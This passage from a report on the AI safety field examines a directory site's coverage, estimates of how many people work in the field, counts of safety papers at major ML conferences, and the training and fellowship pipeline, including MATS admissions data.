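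The map covers government bodies somewhat better. It includes the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, the European AI Office and two Chinese bodies, but omits the AI safety institutes that Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore each set up in 2024.

Work in languages other than English is hard to find on the map but fairly easy to find on the communities page. Only one map entry, a Spanish site called RiesgosIA.org, mentions another language in its description. The communities page lists two Spanish-language groups, a French one and six Russian ones, including a chat for readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. It also lists student groups at three Nigerian universities. So people outside the English-speaking countries are interested, and the map may be missing some of their organizations. Many of them may also have a reading group but no organization yet.

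AI ethics is almost entirely absent from the map. A few entries come close, such as the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, but the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two of the best-known organizations working on present harms, are missing. The Cornell lab in the list above got its whole grant from SFF's Fairness Track, a separate panel of evaluators for that kind of work.

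This is consistent with the site's purpose. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 draft of the homepage, describes the lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI". That is narrower than the simple definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined, though it is reasonable for a directory to cover a narrow subject. But because the site is called AISafety.com, a student worried about biased hiring software might reasonably conclude that nobody in AI safety works on it.

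The team also doesn't apply the narrow definition very strictly. The map includes Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers psychiatry and genetics as well as AI, and Rethink Wellbeing, which helps altruists with their mental health. Neither has much more to do with extinction than some of the missing organizations, but both are familiar to people in effective altruism and the rationalist community. The team seems to choose entries partly by subject and partly by whether the community already knows them.

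### Does a listing mean approval?

The map includes organizations that strongly oppose each other, so a listing can't mean approval in general. For example, it lists both Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, and xAI, which is trying to build it.

The descriptions are less neutral. The team says Google DeepMind has "a strong safety team", while its short entry on OpenAI mentions that roughly half of the company's safety researchers left during 2024. The order of entries also seems to involve some judgement. The training programmes are listed in three alphabetical groups, apparently ranked by prominence, and the first group has only five names: AISafety.info, BlueDot Impact, MATS, ML4Good and the Talos Fellowship.

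The draft homepage goes further by recommending specific options. It labels BlueDot's course "Standard intro course" and SFF "Best for medium to large projects". SFF also pays the site's two salaries, which the team discloses on its draft *About us* page but not on the homepage. The recommendation may well be right, because SFF is one of the largest funders in the field. The team writes that its paid members decide only by what they think will do the most good, and that this has proved "totally aligned" with what the funder wants. That is reassuring if the worry is pressure from SFF, but it doesn't help an organization whose aims differ from both the team's and SFF's.

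A commenter pointed out that AI Panic, a newsletter hostile to the field, had also used the map in an article called "The Doomer's Dilemma". Robertson replied that the writer "appears to be quite a fan of the map".

### How many people use it

The team's announcements don't give visitor numbers. Similarweb (2025), a company that measures web traffic, estimates that AISafety.com had 38,800 visits in October 2025, compared with 279,500 for the Alignment Forum and 1.8 million for LessWrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since people return to a forum every day but may need a directory only a few times. If most of the visits to AISafety.com were from people choosing a course or a career, 38,800 would be a lot.

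There is very little evidence about what visitors do next. One reader of the map announcement wrote that the site's donation guide had led them to make a small donation, and that they had nearly missed the link.

Newcomers would also like to know their chances of being accepted. One reader asked the team to publish each funder's acceptance rate, because software engineers with families to support were afraid to leave their jobs without knowing the odds. Robertson wondered whether low rates would put people off, and the reader replied that they hadn't met anyone overconfident about getting funding. In August 2026 the team began to show how hard each event or training programme is to get into and what it costs or pays, according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. This should help people rule out programmes that don't suit them, though a general indication of difficulty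 is less informative than an acceptance rate.

### Maps for other purposes

A map of organizations shows who is working, but not which work nobody is doing. After 6 to 12 months of learning about the field, one relative newcomer found no single overview of all the work that people were doing or should be doing to make AI safe, so they drew one. It links the different kinds of work to show how each is supposed to contribute. The newcomer hoped that others would use it to find bottlenecks and missing pieces, but didn't try to identify them. This kind of map is harder to make because people can agree that an organization exists but disagree about whether its work is necessary.

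Outsiders who want somewhere to start may do better with a short list. *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*, from the introductory site AISafety.info, briefly explains what a few programmes involve. BlueDot's course, for example, took 3.5 hours of reading and 1.5 hours of group discussion a week for eight weeks. But explanations go out of date faster than links. One version of the page still used MATS's old name, SERI MATS, and sent readers to AISafety.com for current programmes and application dates.

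Donors need something different because they have to compare organizations. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a 2026 project in which organizations maintain their own profiles and reviewers publish opinions on what deserves money. To test it, the builders planned a $1 million grant round with Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. Self-maintained profiles would save a small team a lot of checking, but organizations have a reason to flatter themselves. The project therefore depends on reviewers being willing to criticize them in public, even though the reviewers may later apply to the same funders.

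## How large is the field, and who stands behind its growth?

Counting people gives a better idea of the field's size than counting entries on a map. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that nearly 120 organizations together have about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or part-time work that adds up to the same amount. About 600 of the FTEs are in technical research, and the other 500 are in policy, governance, forecasting or advocacy.

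### From team pages to a growth rate

McAleese, a software engineer, used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organizations. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave him further data. McAleese checked each organization's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic (40), METR (31), which tests what AI models can do, and Google DeepMind (30).

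He had made a similar estimate in 2022, of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The yearly growth between two such estimates is

(later number / earlier number)^(1 / years) − 1

Technical FTEs grew from 300 to 600 in three years, a compound rate of 26% a year. But the post gives an annual rate of 21%, based on an exponential curve fitted to every year from 2010 to 2025.

The difference arises mainly because McAleese didn't have staff numbers for earlier years, so he gave each organization its 2025 staff for every year since its founding. His figures therefore include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute add 10 each, for a total of 50. Going from 50 people to 604 (the exact total for 2025) in 15 years takes growth of 18% a year. If DeepMind had begun with one safety researcher, the 2010 total would be 21 and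 the growth rate 25%. McAleese's 2022 model had assumed that each organization started with one person and grew steadily, and it produced a rate of 28%. A reader who had been around in 2015 objected that the newer figure for that year was too high and guessed 30 people at most. McAleese agreed and explained how he had filled in the earlier years.

We can use his tables to see how much the assumption matters. In the last column below, we assign the organizations that existed by 2022 their 2025 staff counts and calculate growth from there.

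| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Yearly growth between estimates | Yearly growth if older organizations never changed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 17% |

The last column is probably too low, because many of these organizations have hired since 2022. The 71% for non-technical work is almost certainly too high. In the 2025 table, organizations founded by 2022 have 294 non-technical FTEs, nearly three times McAleese's 2022 estimate for the whole category. Some of them surely grew, but he also seems to have counted more kinds of organization in 2025. The 2025 list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on a much wider range of AI issues than catastrophic risk.

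The post also gives a growth rate of about 30% for non-technical work, based on a straight-line fit. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises, and 30% can only be a rough average.

Governments account for a substantial share of the recent growth. In the two tables, organizations founded after 2022 have about 440 FTEs. Roughly 135 of these, or three in ten, work at three public bodies: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

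### Who the count misses

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, which left out many academics who work on safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to such a group. The researcher also said that Chinese groups were missing and that the center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 listed in the table. McAleese accepted the main point and said he might add an "other" category.

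Other errors inflate the count. The table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, though a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of the work was specifically about advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, until a reader noticed.

Another reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 he estimated that there had been under 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his new estimate for that year was over 100. The reader argued that if he was always discovering people who had been there for years, his present total was probably 50–100% too low as well. This argument is good in general but weaker here, because much of the revision came from the switch to constant staff numbers.

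The numbers for BlueDot Impact's courses are better evidence of an undercount. According to 80,000 Hours, the courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety jobs. That is almost as many people as McAleese found in the entire field, and many people in the field never took a BlueDot course. BlueDot may define an AI safety job more loosely than McAleese does, but its definition would have to be much looser to explain the discrepancy.

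McAleese probably also undercounts safety staff at the AI companies. He lists 85 technical and 20 governance FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, but one reader thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the leading companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the figure as roughly 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese lists 25.

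The count in Olson's column may include people who moderate content or write usage policies, and Mentat notes that she doesn't disclose how she counted. Still, using her figure instead of McAleese's would raise his total from about 1,100 to nearly 1,400.

Estimates that don't start from a list of organizations tend to be higher. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, gives 80,000 Hours' estimate that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. That is far higher than its January 2023 estimate, which Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident", based on his knowledge of the organizations, that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of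 thousands. He adds that 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) but has not published them.

McAleese had not published an update by June 2026, and people were still linking to his 2025 post in July. The field probably has between 1,500 and a few thousand people in 2026, depending mostly on how many academics and company staff are counted. The 1,100 figure is more useful as a minimum for organizations that specialize in the subject.

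Readers of the post also disagreed about whether a field of this size is small. One compared it with the 690,900 FTEs in green jobs in the UK in 2023, and another replied that most of those people aren't researchers. McAleese preferred to compare it with single technical projects. He said, using numbers from ChatGPT, that the Human Genome Project had around 3,000 researchers and that about as many work on site at CERN. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The first reader granted that this many might be enough, but thought having too few people was a much worse mistake than having too many.

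### Is the rest of AI growing faster?

One reader argued that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than the 21% in McAleese's post. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, growth of 78% a year, though many of the new hires presumably work in non-research jobs such as sales and support. The number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years, or grew by 41% a year.

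In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) estimates a larger gap, with the number of working safety researchers growing 25% a year while frontier AI companies double or triple in size. He runs a training programme and wants more people to start safety organizations. He acknowledges this conflict of interest and says his claims have less support than he would like. His 25% figure is also not fully independent of McAleese's estimate, which used data from him.

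If the number of safety researchers grows by 26% a year and the number of capabilities researchers by 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers halves in about ten years. If safety grows by 25% a year and capabilities doubles every year, the ratio halves in about 18 months. Kidd would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would be six times larger.

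If we count papers instead of people, however, safety has been catching up with the rest of AI very quickly.

### 2,328 conference papers

In 2026 a small team with a grant from BlueDot tried to find every AI safety paper at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They gave the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from China. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety (meaning frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

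| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The model found 2,328 safety papers, 4.2% of the total. The yearly number rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the conferences grew 4.4-fold and safety's share of their papers grew 25-fold. The 2026 count already exceeds the total for 2025, even though it doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

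Both multiples depend heavily on the count of nine papers for 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the rise was only about 55-fold. The growth since 2023 is calculated from larger numbers and is still nearly tenfold.

Four subjects account for 73% of the papers: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model (657 papers); training methods for alignment (457); robustness to inputs designed to fool a model (298); and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses (286). The next largest are safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

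Some subjects that the community discusses a lot hardly appear in the conference papers. There are 34 papers on scheming and deception and nine on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned. Only five are on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them. Each paper is counted under only one subject, so some work on control may be under monitoring (53 papers) or safeguards. Much of the other work on these subjects probably never went to these conferences. When researchers collected the alignment literature in 2022, they found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 full-length preprints. A count of conference papers mostly measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

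### What a classifier can get wrong

Because safety papers are a small minority, even a low error rate on the other papers could distort the safety total. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other 53,466 papers as safety, that would add 535 papers, nearly a quarter of the safety total. The team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can check it, but their write-up doesn't give an error rate.

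Even if all nine papers from 2019 were mistakes, the model would have wrongly included only 0.3% of that year's papers. At the same rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it included in 2026 would be false positives, so random errors can't explain the rise.

Borderline papers are a bigger problem, and there are far more of them now. The team found the boundary between frontier safety and its neighbours, such as work on hallucination, explainability and fairness, "inherently fuzzy". They also considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk but found that language models judge this badly. A model given only the title and abstract also depends on how authors describe their work, so part of the increase is probably old lines of research under a new name. Someone who tricked an image classifier in 2019 would probably have called it a robustness problem, but someone who does something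 similar to a chatbot today has good reason to call it safety, because the subject is popular.

Definitions make a large difference too. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research, compared with 0.7% in the conference data for 2019 to 2022. ETO covered many more publications, but it also included fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which the 2026 team put in other classes. ETO explained that there was no "authoritative Journal of AI Safety to consult", so its staff had to write their own definition and label articles to train their classifier. By ETO's count, the yearly output of safety articles grew by 315% from 2017 to 2022, or about 33% a year.

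### Which organizations are behind the papers

The 2026 team also searched the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. About 600 papers, roughly a quarter, had a confirmed connection to at least one of the listed groups.

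The ranking of organizations depends on how one assigns credit. When each paper goes to the organization that seems to have led it, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When every author's affiliation counts, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. The first method favours training programmes, since a paper can count as a MATS paper merely because MATS appears in its acknowledgements, whereas a company gets credit only if its own researchers lead the work. The team acknowledges that this method also favours Mila. The companies' totals are higher under the second method because their researchers often mentor or join projects that others lead.

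Far more papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) than any other philanthropic funder. It appears in 120, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects in effective altruism, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy's share is only about 5% of all the papers, but the true share is higher because the search covered only part of each paper's acknowledgements and authors don't always mention indirect funding. For example, a MATS fellow may thank MATS but not the foundation that helped pay for it.

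Most of the growth has come from people with no detected connection to the safety community's institutions. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The number of linked papers rose 30-fold, but more than 800 papers had no detected link. The team thinks it missed about 10% of affiliations, which would not change these results much.

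People inside the field give more credit to its institutions. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred of them, and 80,000 Hours reports that over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path. These results are compatible, because the survey reached people who work in AI safety, while many of the people who wrote the new papers may not consider themselves part of the field.

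### Why papers have grown faster than people

Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's estimate of the number of people in the field rose 2.75-fold, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose 15.5-fold. The two counts mostly cover different people, and researchers are very unlikely to have become five or six times as productive.

Suppose a professor has five doctoral students who work on making image classifiers reliable. In 2024 they switch to studying how users get chatbots to ignore their safety training, and a year later they publish four papers at NeurIPS. The number of safety papers rises by four, but McAleese's total doesn't change, because the group isn't on his list and nobody there has joined an AI safety organization. Some of the students may return to other subjects after they graduate. A university group can change its subject in months, while a new nonprofit first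 has to find funding and hire people.

Short training programmes have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, more than three times the number of technical FTEs McAleese found a year earlier. A fellow who spends three months on a project counts as a quarter of an FTE that year but can be the first author of a paper.

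More papers don't necessarily mean proportionally more progress on catastrophic risk. Another newcomer to the field built a database of close to 4,000 safety papers published since 2020. They started from about 350 known papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read the likely ones. Their impression, after a month of work, was that most of the papers were not substantive and that many academics write mainly to be cited. This is only one person's view, and they did find the database useful for planning projects. The team behind the conference data also concluded that the field should improve the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, not just increase the number of papers and researchers.

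## How do career and training services turn interest into jobs?

Most people who want to work in AI safety go through several short programmes before they get a salaried job. They usually start with a student group or an online course, then get some practical training, then do a fellowship under a mentor. Many skip or repeat a step. The early steps accept a fairly large share of applicants, while the best-known fellowships pay well and reject nearly everyone.

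### Student groups, courses and advice

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) runs an introductory fellowship, a reading group with a two-hour meeting and a meal each week. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, more than 100 people apply each semester, and in the past about half got in. Most have been Harvard students or postdocs, but working professionals can apply too.

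University groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, according to 80,000 Hours. They depend heavily on their organizers. Kairos, a nonprofit, trains organizers through its Pathfinder Fellowship, and says the fellowship had 65 people at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025.

People without a group nearby can take an online course from BlueDot Impact, which has only seven staff. BlueDot now offers more than a general introduction. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists November deadlines for a course on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), a course on governing frontier AI, and a week in San Francisco for people who want to start an organization.

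80,000 Hours, which offers one-to-one career calls, used to cover many causes. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, though it kept its older material online. The menu on its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, reflects this focus. It has a separate heading for "AI careers", and its list of core problems starts with loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power and puts global health sixth out of seven. This order is reasonable if AGI is only a few years away, but a student deciding between AI and global health should know that 80,000 Hours already prioritises AI.

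Smaller services have mostly offered advice calls. AI Safety Support gave newcomers free career calls, and for a time it also handled money and administration for MATS, now an independent nonprofit. Volunteers at AI Safety Quest offered "navigation calls" to help people work out what to do next. These calls are cheap and suit people who feel lost, but they depend on a few people having spare time.

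### Learning to do the work

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), an in-person bootcamp in London, tries to teach engineers to run experiments on language models, a skill that reading about alignment doesn't teach. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and it asks applicants to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability. Anyone who doesn't get a place can work through the full curriculum online, but without teachers or classmates.

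SPAR, also run by Kairos, lets people try research for the first time without leaving their job or degree. It is part-time and remote, and it matches each participant with a mentor's project. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants in 55 countries working on 80 projects. AI Safety Camp is similar. Project leaders propose ideas, and volunteers apply to join their teams, which work online for a few months. It accepted team applications from 13 to 29 November 2026.

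SPAR is easier to get into than the full-time fellowships. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) puts the acceptance rate for one round at around 18% and recommends applying to about five projects, not all with famous mentors. yeedrag first received an email saying that every project had rejected them. Two mentors who had interviewed them then wrote to ask whether they had got in, and were surprised to hear that they hadn't. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after talking to Kairos. An applicant whose mentors hadn't written would have had no reason to question the email.

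Several full-time fellowships compete for people who have got this far:

| Programme | Place | Length | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Cambridge, UK | 10 weeks | Stipend, meals, transport, visas |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, food, office, travel support |
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $19,200, housing, food, travel |
| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |

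Pivotal's nine-week programme in London has taken people ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience, according to its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. GovAI runs fellowships for research on AI governance. One ran from January to April 2026, and the next will be in London and Washington in summer 2027.

Larkin cites rough acceptance rates from a May 2026 guide on LessWrong: 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, close to 20% for part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for Anthropic's own fellowship, which had over 2,000 applicants.

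### Getting into MATS

MATS is the largest and best known of these programmes. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, chosen from 115 mentor applicants (MATS, *Summer 2025*). The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS then added its first autumn cohort and announced a move to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026). If each were the size of the summer 2026 cohort, MATS would take about 360 fellows a year.

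In summer 2022 MATS accepted about a third of its applicants. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%. Transformer reported late that year that applications had risen about 20-fold in three years. The figures for summer 2026 come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
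| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to an interview or work test | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS was slightly easier to get into in 2026 than in 2025. If 98 fellows were 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, about 2,300 people applied for that cohort, so the number applying for a summer place seems to have levelled off. Total applications may still be rising, since MATS runs three cohorts a year. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants (569) had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so adding up applications across cohorts would count many people more than once.

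Each mentor or small group of mentors runs a "stream" with its own research agenda. Before 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. For summer 2026 MATS reviewed applicants centrally first. An LLM screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded everyone else's materials. In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models and is by far the most popular, the grades went into this formula:

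score = 0.50 × *R* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

*R* is research skill, *T* is technical skill and *S* is soft skills. Technical skill is weighted 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also multiplied *R* by 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

Suppose Ania scores 80 out of 100 for research, soft skills and software, 70 for machine learning and 60 for mathematics. Her technical score is 71. If her experience counts as direct, her total is 76.9. A physicist with the same marks but "distant" experience gets 60.9, and perfect technical marks would make up only about 10 of the 16 points between them. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, and it does take people with no background in machine learning, but this formula put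 them at a large disadvantage.

MATS describes a three-stage application process for its winter 2027 cohort, which starts on 19 January. Applicants first send their background, two long answers and the names of two referees, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass then apply to particular streams, but those on the empirical track first take further tests, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Finally, mentors read the applications, interview or test the people they like, and rank them. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make offers. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026.

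MATS does not let applicants use an LLM to write any part of their application unless a particular test allows it, although it used one to grade them. The difference is fair because mentors want to know how the applicant thinks. But the rule needed to be clear, because MATS found in May 2026 that text flagged by an AI detector was already counting against applicants implicitly.

### How good is the selection?

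MATS (2026) reviewed its own admissions by comparing five cohorts' applications with what happened afterwards. In a random pair of summer 2026 applicants, one ranked by a stream and one not ranked by any, the ranked applicant had the higher overall score 82% of the time. That figure is partly circular, because applicants with low scores never reached the mentors. Among those who did, it was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. The score is useful for ruling people out but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

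The standard coding test, CodeSignal, did worse. In three cohorts it predicted who got in but had essentially no correlation with how mentors later rated the fellows. This is partly to be expected, because scores vary little among fellows when a programme admits mostly high scorers. Still, MATS's analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

In three successive MATS cohorts, all the information in an application combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Those ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors based all four on one overall impression. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though selection methods changed. According to the analysis, the pool of applicants matters more than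 how MATS chooses among them.

References from people at AI safety organizations predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. They predicted fellows' later ratings only modestly, and other parts of the application accounted for most of that relationship. The analysis still recommends pointing these references out to mentors. This would take little effort, but it would also help the people who need it least, those who already know someone in the field.

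Successful applicants also describe a lot of luck. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes how a mathematics and computer science graduate got into the OpenAI safety team's stream for autumn 2026. The applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV and scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the range. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, and Astra and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had already turned them down. One detailed essay about an experiment they would like to run seems to have made the difference. They then had a 25-minute interview, got an offer within days, and withdrew from a master's programme they were about to start at Carnegie Mellon.

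One applicant spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole application but thinks 24 would have been enough. Another, yeedrag, spent 22 hours. If each of the 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 spent 20 hours, that adds up to about eight years of full-time work to fill 126 places. Some of that time is useful practice in thinking about research, but most of the applicants then have to start again somewhere else. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes share the names of promising people they reject, or let them go straight to an interview at another programme. Many application forms already include a request for permission to share data this way.

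### Twelve weeks, and then the extension

Each week, fellows spend 40 hours on their research and meet their mentor for at least an hour. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck and gives advice on careers and publishing. Fellows share an office, meals and housing. They submit a research plan midway through the programme and present a poster at the end, at a symposium for people from the field.

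About 75% of fellows then continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS also pays for. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of fellows' total time in the programme, according to MATS (2026), so calling it "a 12-week fellowship" is slightly misleading. MATS grants extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. In recent cohorts it accepted about 80% of applicants. Fellows who want to stay therefore have a good reason to choose a project that will have something to show after 12 weeks over a deep question that may take a year to make progress on.

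The results are mostly papers. In January 2026 MATS counted over 160 papers with more than 7,800 citations and an h-index of 40, meaning that at least 40 of the papers had each been cited at least 40 times. It now counts over 215 papers, with more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59. Older papers are still being cited, so the rise in citations doesn't come only from new work. Fellows have also founded more than 30 organizations and research teams, including Apollo Research.

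A fellowship doesn't guarantee a job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organizations have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. The organizations therefore hire very selectively, and AI is raising the standard further by doing more of the work beginners used to do.

Shared offices help people stay in touch with employers while they look for work. Constellation in Berkeley hosts Astra, and the London Initiative for Safe AI hosts LASR Labs, so fellows work in the same building as many other people in the field. Small grants, for example from the Long-Term Future Fund, can pay for a few months of independent research between positions. Other grants cover only computing. Thinking Machines, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own model-training service to people doing safety research on open-weight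 models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits are generous for someone who already has a salary, but they don't cover living costs.

Experienced people have had more trouble with this route. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Two new programmes are meant for senior people. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 people a year to pursue their own research agendas for 6 to 24 months, and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. Anthropic opened a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers in autumn 2026. Its residents spend six weeks to six months working on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, and Anthropic (2026) says that it pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year.

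### How the route steers people

Mentors have the most direct influence on what newcomers work on, because they usually propose the projects. How much choice a fellow gets depends on the stream, as the descriptions in MATS's *Summer 2026* show. In a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In one on AI control, the mentor proposes several projects, but fellows can pitch their own. In one on agent foundations, the mentor and fellow discuss options and aim to choose a topic by the second week.

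Fellows in the largest group of mentors, the "megastream", start with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations present projects they would like to see done. Fellows try some out for about a week and submit their preferences. From the second week, each works under the researcher who pitched their project. This is a good way to find projects that experienced people think are worth doing, but it also means that a few dozen people, many of them at AI companies, largely decide what these fellows learn to do.

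In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorts the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by subject to see which kinds of research the field is betting on. Garg, who had been applying to such programmes mostly without success, describes the projects as "more like a bet than a menu", since each one trains somebody in a particular kind of research.

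Most people who do AI safety fellowships do research. Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 300 people will do other kinds of fellowship in 2026, about 15% of the number of research fellows. Of the 126 people who received offers from MATS for summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track, though many had chosen others as well. Even people who could easily do something else often choose research, as most participants in Kairos's programme for student organizers have done. 80,000 Hours also reports that one policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while the organization behind it found only a few qualified people to help run it.

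Programmes can turn out good researchers without turning out the right mix of people. MATS has begun to adjust its mix. In autumn 2026 it added a track for founders and field-builders because, according to its *Founding & Field-Building*, there are more promising ideas than managers to take them on.

Career advisers influence newcomers earlier, before they have chosen a subject. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an adviser can do harm by sending someone to a job where they achieve less than they would have elsewhere, or by putting off a talented person who had other good options. It thinks such cases are much rarer than the good ones, partly because people notice when advice doesn't suit them. They probably do notice when the advice is about whether they would enjoy management, but this is less convincing for advice about which problems matter most, because newcomers ask for that advice when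 they can't yet judge the answer.

The 80,000 Hours job board also reaches people who never visit it, through the jobs page on AISafety.com. If the board leaves out an employer, many job-seekers won't find that employer elsewhere in the community's directories.

### Should advisers recommend jobs at AI companies?

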